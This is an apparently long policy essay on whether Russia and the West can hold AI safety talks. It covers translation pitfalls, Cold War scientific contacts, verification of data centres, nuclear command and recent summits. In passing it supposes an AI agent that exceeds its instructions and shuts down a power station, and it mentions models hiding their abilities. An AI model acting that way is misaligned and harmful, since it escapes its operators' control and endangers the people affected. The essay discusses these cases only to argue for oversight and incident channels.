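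If humanity survives for long, people yet to be born will outnumber everyone born so far. The Latecomer cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. At roughly 130 million births a year, as many more would be born in the next 900 years. But this would not have persuaded Fedorov, because nobody can repay a debt to one person by helping two others. He also wanted resurrection to replace birth, so his ideal future would contain none of the new people who matter so much to longtermists.

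MacAskill would also object to the common task because Fedorov wanted to give everyone a single purpose and had no place for people who refused it. MacAskill fears "value lock-in", in which one set of values governs the world for an extremely long time, and he worries that AI could bring it about. He puts the chance of lock-in above 80 per cent eventually and above 10 per cent this century, though The Latecomer's essay notes that he does not explain how he reached these figures. He would like humanity to spend centuries reflecting before it spreads to the stars.

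Yet Fedorov's premises give a strong reason to delay dangerous technology. If science can eventually raise all the dead, people who die during the delay can still be raised later, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to raise them.

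## What helps and what hinders talks between Russia and the West on AI safety?

Russia's war against Ukraine is the main obstacle to talks with the West on AI safety. Sanctions, mistrust and terms that translate badly also hinder them. The most promising subject is the use of AI in nuclear command, a narrow topic that Russian, Chinese and American officials reportedly discussed in November 2026. Otherwise, Russia and the United States appear to have no regular exchange on AI safety, either between governments or among independent experts.

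### Safety, control and alignment in Russian

The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security. It appears in *tekhnika bezopasnosti*, the accident-prevention rules taught to factory workers, and in the name of the FSB, the Federal Security Service. English-speaking AI researchers usually say "safety" for harm that nobody intended and "security" for protection against attackers. If an American institute invites Russians to discuss the *bezopasnost* of AI, the Russian side may therefore send an expert on cyberattacks when the Americans want to discuss AI systems that develop unintended goals. The English list of research areas in the Russian AI Alliance's *The International AI Alliance is holding a series of foresight sessions* (2025) has a heading for "security, trust, and explainability", where a Western list would probably say "safety".

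*Upravlenie* is even broader, covering driving a car, managing a company and governing a country. Kirtchik translates Dmitry Pospelov's *situatsionnoe upravlenie* as "situational management" but sometimes adds "control" in brackets. In a text about AI, the word may mean rules for the companies that build a system or the operator's ability to steer it.

The Russian word *kontrol* looks like "control" but often means checking, and a *kontrolyor* on a bus inspects tickets. It can also have the stronger English meaning, as in *kontrol nad vooruzheniyami*, the term Russian diplomats use for arms control. Vesti reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov spoke in October 2026 of preserving human *kontrol* over significant decisions. He could have meant that a person must make each decision or that a person must be able to review it, and reviewing a missile launch afterwards would be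 useless. Putin was clearer on this point at the Valdai Club, where he said that the final decision must rest with a human (Life.ru quotes him in full).

"Alignment" has several competing Russian translations. *Soglasovanie*, "bringing into agreement", is also the everyday word for getting a document approved by every department concerned. *Vyravnivanie* is more literal, but it is also the word for levelling a floor. Some specialists write the English word in Cyrillic letters, which doesn't explain the term to people who don't already know it.

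### One sentence in translation

A panel at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 discussed how governments could coordinate on AI safety. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the panellists saw the next one to two years as the time to establish "effective AI safety governance before capabilities advance beyond current evaluation and control mechanisms".

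A fluent translator might write *effektivnoe upravlenie bezopasnostyu II, prezhde chem vozmozhnosti prevzoidut nyneshnie mekhanizmy otsenki i kontrolya*, where *II* is the Russian abbreviation for AI. Each word is a defensible translation, but four of them can mislead.

| English | Russian | What a reader may understand |
|---|---|---|
| governance | *upravlenie* | management by whoever is in charge |
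| safety | *bezopasnost* | protection from attackers |
| capabilities | *vozmozhnosti* | opportunities |
| control | *kontrol* | inspection |

A reader who took all four terms this way would see the sentence as a call for "effective management of AI security before the opportunities exceed the present means of assessment and inspection". The panellists were worried that AI might soon become too capable for anyone to test or restrain, but the Russian sentence, read this way, could be an agency's request for more inspectors in a promising industry.

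Translators can avoid most of this by using longer phrases, such as "preventing harm that nobody intended" for safety and "the ability to stop the system" for control. Negotiators could agree on a glossary and test it by having a second translator translate the Russian back into English. But better translation would not settle disputes over substance. Russia voted against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, for example, even though its diplomats understood them.

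### From Tbilisi to Afghanistan

Soviet and American AI researchers once had regular contact. From 1973 they discussed setting up an international laboratory for computational sciences. In September 1975, 220 foreign scientists, more than a hundred of them from the United States, attended the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the international committee, whose members included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of American AI research, and Aksel Berg, who led the Soviet council on cybernetics.

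A joint Soviet-American working group then studied the use of computers in economics and management. In 1977 Soviet scientists spent two weeks in the United States visiting MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Xerox and IBM research centres, and government organisations. That year Germogen Pospelov and the British researcher Donald Michie also organised an international meeting at Repino, near Leningrad.

Both governments wanted to show that détente, the easing of Cold War tension, was working, but Kirtchik also finds practical interest on both sides. The Soviet visitors concluded that they were about level with the Americans in theory and well behind in money, training and equipment. They also admired how efficiently American scientists shared their results.

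The cooperation slowed at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and a month later it arrested the physicist and human-rights campaigner Andrei Sakharov and exiled him to Gorky. Its repression of the wider human-rights movement did further damage. The AI researchers had no part in these decisions, but their exchange depended on good relations between their governments.

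The researchers in the earlier talks were discussing how to make computers more useful, so either side could drop the subject without feeling less safe. In 1983, Soviet and American scientists compared their calculations of nuclear winter, a shared danger, even though political relations were much worse than during the computing talks. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a specific danger may be a better basis for new talks than general cooperation.

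The official meetings also missed important people. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whom the official Soviet AI programme left out, took no part in the international AI congresses held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. A Western organiser who invited only the foreign ministry's university and the large companies of the AI Alliance could make the same mistake today by leaving out independent groups such as Monoid.

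### What arms control can teach about checking

Arms-control negotiators limit things that inspectors can see. The New START treaty between Russia and the United States capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side declared where its weapons were and could inspect the other's up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

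Inspectors can catch violations without visiting every site. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and is breaking an agreement at five of them. If inspectors choose 18 at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. A government that wanted to avoid exposure might find that risk too high.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. They usually can when it is a missile, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a weather model or an AI that could attack computer networks. If inspectors recognised a violation only half the time, their chance of catching the country would fall to about 38 per cent. A trained model is also easy to hide, because someone can copy it onto storage drives and carry it away.

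The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent for checking compliance without exposing all of a country's secrets. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors examined large shipments as they left, including by X-ray. They could tell whether a banned missile was inside without learning the full design of the permitted one. An AI agreement would need a similar compromise, such as equipment that records how much computing a training run used but does not reveal the model. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and they would probably need to develop it together.

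A promise about AI in nuclear command would be harder to check than a limit on data centres, since neither side will let the other read its launch software. Such a promise could still be worth having, but compliance would depend on each side's interest in avoiding an accidental war.

### Summits, the UN and BRICS

The West has held its main discussions of AI safety without Russia. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, but Russia did not. Russia also did not sign the declarations of the summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025.

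The New Delhi panel included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a vice-president of the World Bank. Digital Watch lists no Russian speaker on the panel, though Russians may have attended other parts of the summit. The next summit is due to take place in Switzerland, which applies the European Union's sanctions against Russia.

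As a member of the United Nations, Russia can join its talks on AI without an invitation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 AI experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. This suits Russia's view that governments should make the rules. But a meeting of nearly 200 states is a poor place to discuss how a model hides its abilities, let alone how a warning system works.

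Russia also belongs to BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China, India and Brazil. In July 2025 the group's leaders issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. BRICS gives Russia regular contact with China, a leading developer of AI, but neither the United States nor any EU country is a member.

Some of Russia's work with China deals directly with safety. In June 2025 Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, took part in a seminar on a joint study of global AI safety and governance. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, ran the study. It planned to present the final report that November, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Participates in Discussion on Global AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Western researchers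 who work with Chinese colleagues could therefore reach Russian experts through them.

Other Russian contacts abroad are more about building AI than making it safe. In spring 2025 the Russian AI Alliance and its partners held sessions on the future of AI research in Morocco, the United Arab Emirates, China and Serbia. The Chinese scientists were cautious at first, but then agreed to exchange information regularly with the Russians about language models that do not use the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots.

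Unofficial contact with people who study extinction risk is harder to find. The Belarusian website ictt.by advertised an online round table in March 2025 titled "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?" and gave the starting time in Moscow time. The notice names no participants, so it is evidence only that people in the region were invited. Russian and American experts may also have met privately, since organisers often keep such dialogues secret.

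### Nuclear command at Shenzhen

On 11 November 2026, shortly before the leaders of Russia, China and the United States were due to meet in Shenzhen, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. According to The Moscow Times' summary of the story, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), negotiators turned to limits on AI in nuclear command after the Korean peninsula and the war in Ukraine were largely dropped from the agenda. If the anonymous sources are right, officials could discuss AI because they had set their larger disputes aside.

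Xi Jinping, Trump and Putin met for 90 minutes on 19 November, the first talks among the three countries' leaders, according to *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026). They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date for it. A summary that The Korea Times (2026) printed with the same Reuters story mentions UN reform and fuel supplies but no commitment on AI. According to the summary, Putin said the leaders' declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

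The promised dialogue could still take up AI. In 2024 Xi and then-President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Russia would be joining an understanding that China and the United States already have. China may also accept a rule on AI more readily than ordinary arms control. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or America's, and a rule on human control would not require it to give up any warheads.

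Direct talks between Moscow and Washington are less likely. In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia saw signs of American interest in discussing strategic stability, the diplomats' term for reducing the risk of nuclear war. He said a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Russia notes signals from the US on strategic stability* (2026). In October he told the news agency TASS that he saw no basis for resuming the dialogue. Vesti quotes him as saying that the only contacts on arms control were occasional meetings of senior officials at events such as the UN General Assembly.

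### Moscow's objection to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. Six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

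In Moscow's response to the new name, Alimov said that Washington was replacing generally accepted terms and moving away from a human-centred approach, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and Vesti. He linked the change to an American wish for technological dominance and complained of sanctions and the concentration of technology in a few states and corporations. There appears to be no public Russian response to the companies' commitments, although Russian regulators could usefully study outside auditing.

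Alimov was right that the new name confuses the terminology, but his charge is exaggerated, because a new name does not reduce anyone's control over a machine. In the new American usage, the ban on superintelligence that the 2025 petition demanded could be read as covering even spam filters. Any joint text limiting superintelligence would first have to define the word.

The name causes a further problem in Russian, which has separate words for intelligence as a mental ability (*intellekt*) and intelligence as spying (*razvedka*). Vesti translates Trump's term as *superintellekt*, but one of its headlines from early October refers to a *superrazvedka*, or "super-spying", connected with AI. That same week, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a working group on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, as Kommersant reported in *Nice to Meet You, AI Tsar!*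 (2026). A Russian official seeking an American counterpart on AI safety might therefore be directed to the head of the American intelligence services, which would make a frank discussion less likely.

### Is it worth talking?

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. If an AI program had rated the same signals as almost certainly an attack, his doubts could have been harder to defend. Russia and the United States each have an interest in the other keeping an officer like Petrov who has the time and authority to reject a computer's warning.

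A government could promise this and automate its systems anyway, and no inspector could rule that out. A public commitment still gives officers and engineers a rule to cite when someone proposes removing the human. Specialists could also compare research on why operators trust machines too much, without revealing anything about their own weapons.

Accidents are another reason for contact. Suppose an AI agent built to probe a foreign network goes beyond its instructions and shuts down a power station. The targeted country could take this for an act of war. An agreed channel would let the government that deployed the agent explain quickly what had happened. That government could also lie and call a deliberate attack an accident, so it would need to provide evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions and actions.

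Western countries are starting to report problems with AI regularly. In New Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under a voluntary code of conduct. The session's moderator asked about proposals for an international centre to respond to AI incidents. Russia could exchange basic warnings with such a centre without joining a Western alliance.

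Leaders on both sides also say they fear losing control of AI. At Valdai, Putin called the limits on AI in security "a question of humanity's survival". This gives diplomats a place to start, but the two sides may fear different things. Russian officials worry most about AI that foreigners control, while many Western researchers worry that nobody will be able to control it. Negotiators should find out early whether the Russian side is willing to discuss the danger from its own systems.

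The first objection to talks is the war in Ukraine. Ukrainians may reasonably ask why anyone should discuss safety with a government that is attacking them, especially if they are excluded from the talks. One answer is that enemies have the most need to prevent a nuclear accident, and that discussing warning systems does not recognise any conquest. This answer holds only if Western governments refuse to make concessions over Ukraine in exchange for the talks. Moscow may ask for something in return. After the BRICS summit in September, Ryabkov complained of a process in which Washington discussed "secondary" questions while restricting Russia's influence and pushing it out of markets (Govorit Moskva, 2026). He might well consider AI safety one of those secondary questions.

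Sanctions complicate even modest cooperation. A Western laboratory would need legal advice before it paid a Russian researcher or shared unpublished software. The Russian researcher would have to worry about the FSB, which reportedly vets civilian research. Published work avoids many of these problems. For example, Monoid already teaches with free software from a British government institute. Starting with public tests of models would be safer than starting with anything secret.

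Talks with Russia are worth holding even though it lags in AI, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and can use AI that other countries have developed. A weak model in a missile-warning system could be more dangerous than a strong one in a laboratory. In July 2026 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Russia one of the leaders in AI but promised to narrow its lag behind the United States, as Lenta reported. If the only aim were to slow the race to superintelligence, American diplomats would do better to spend their time on China.

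The objection about propaganda is harder to answer. CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* (2026) reports analysts' view that all three leaders gained politically from the Shenzhen summit. AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) describes the meeting as light on substance but immensely symbolic, and says the subjects included cancelling international arrest warrants. Putin has been under one from the International Criminal Court since 2023. A grand summit on AI would give him more pictures with world leaders whether or not it improved safety.

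Low-level technical meetings would give him much less. Specialists could meet without cameras, issue no joint declaration and stop if they produced nothing useful after a year. They could start with a glossary, a contact list for AI incidents and a common description of what "human control" requires before a nuclear launch. These are small aims, but outsiders could examine the result of each.

### Would an appeal to cosmism or cybernetics help?

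A Western negotiator who opened a meeting by citing Nikolai Fedorov would probably sound patronising, as if Russians needed a national myth to understand an argument they can read in translation. The main speaker at the PIR Center seminar divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme that Western researchers also use. Someone who reasons in those terms will want to discuss those three problems.

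Cosmism would also be a poor choice politically. The nationalists of the Izborsky Club present it as Russia's answer to a corrupt West, so a Western visitor who praised it might seem to endorse their programme. Many Russians have no interest in it, and some Orthodox believers consider Fedorov's teaching a heresy. His proposal that armies study the weather together instead of fighting would suit a speech on peace, but it provides no method for checking data centres.

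Cybernetics is more useful because it is partly a technical language. Engineers in Moscow and Boston both know what a feedback loop is, and they can use the idea to explain why a correction may come too late. Norbert Wiener's war-game machine is a clear example of a badly chosen goal, and Russian readers have long had his work in translation. But cybernetics is not only Russian either. Viktor Glushkov did his work in Kyiv, so a Western diplomat who thanked Russia for it would insult Ukrainians and get the history wrong.

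Specific precedents, such as Petrov's decision and the nuclear-winter calculations, would help the talks more than Cosmism or Soviet cybernetics. Russian participants may bring up Fedorov, so their Western colleagues should know enough about him to follow.
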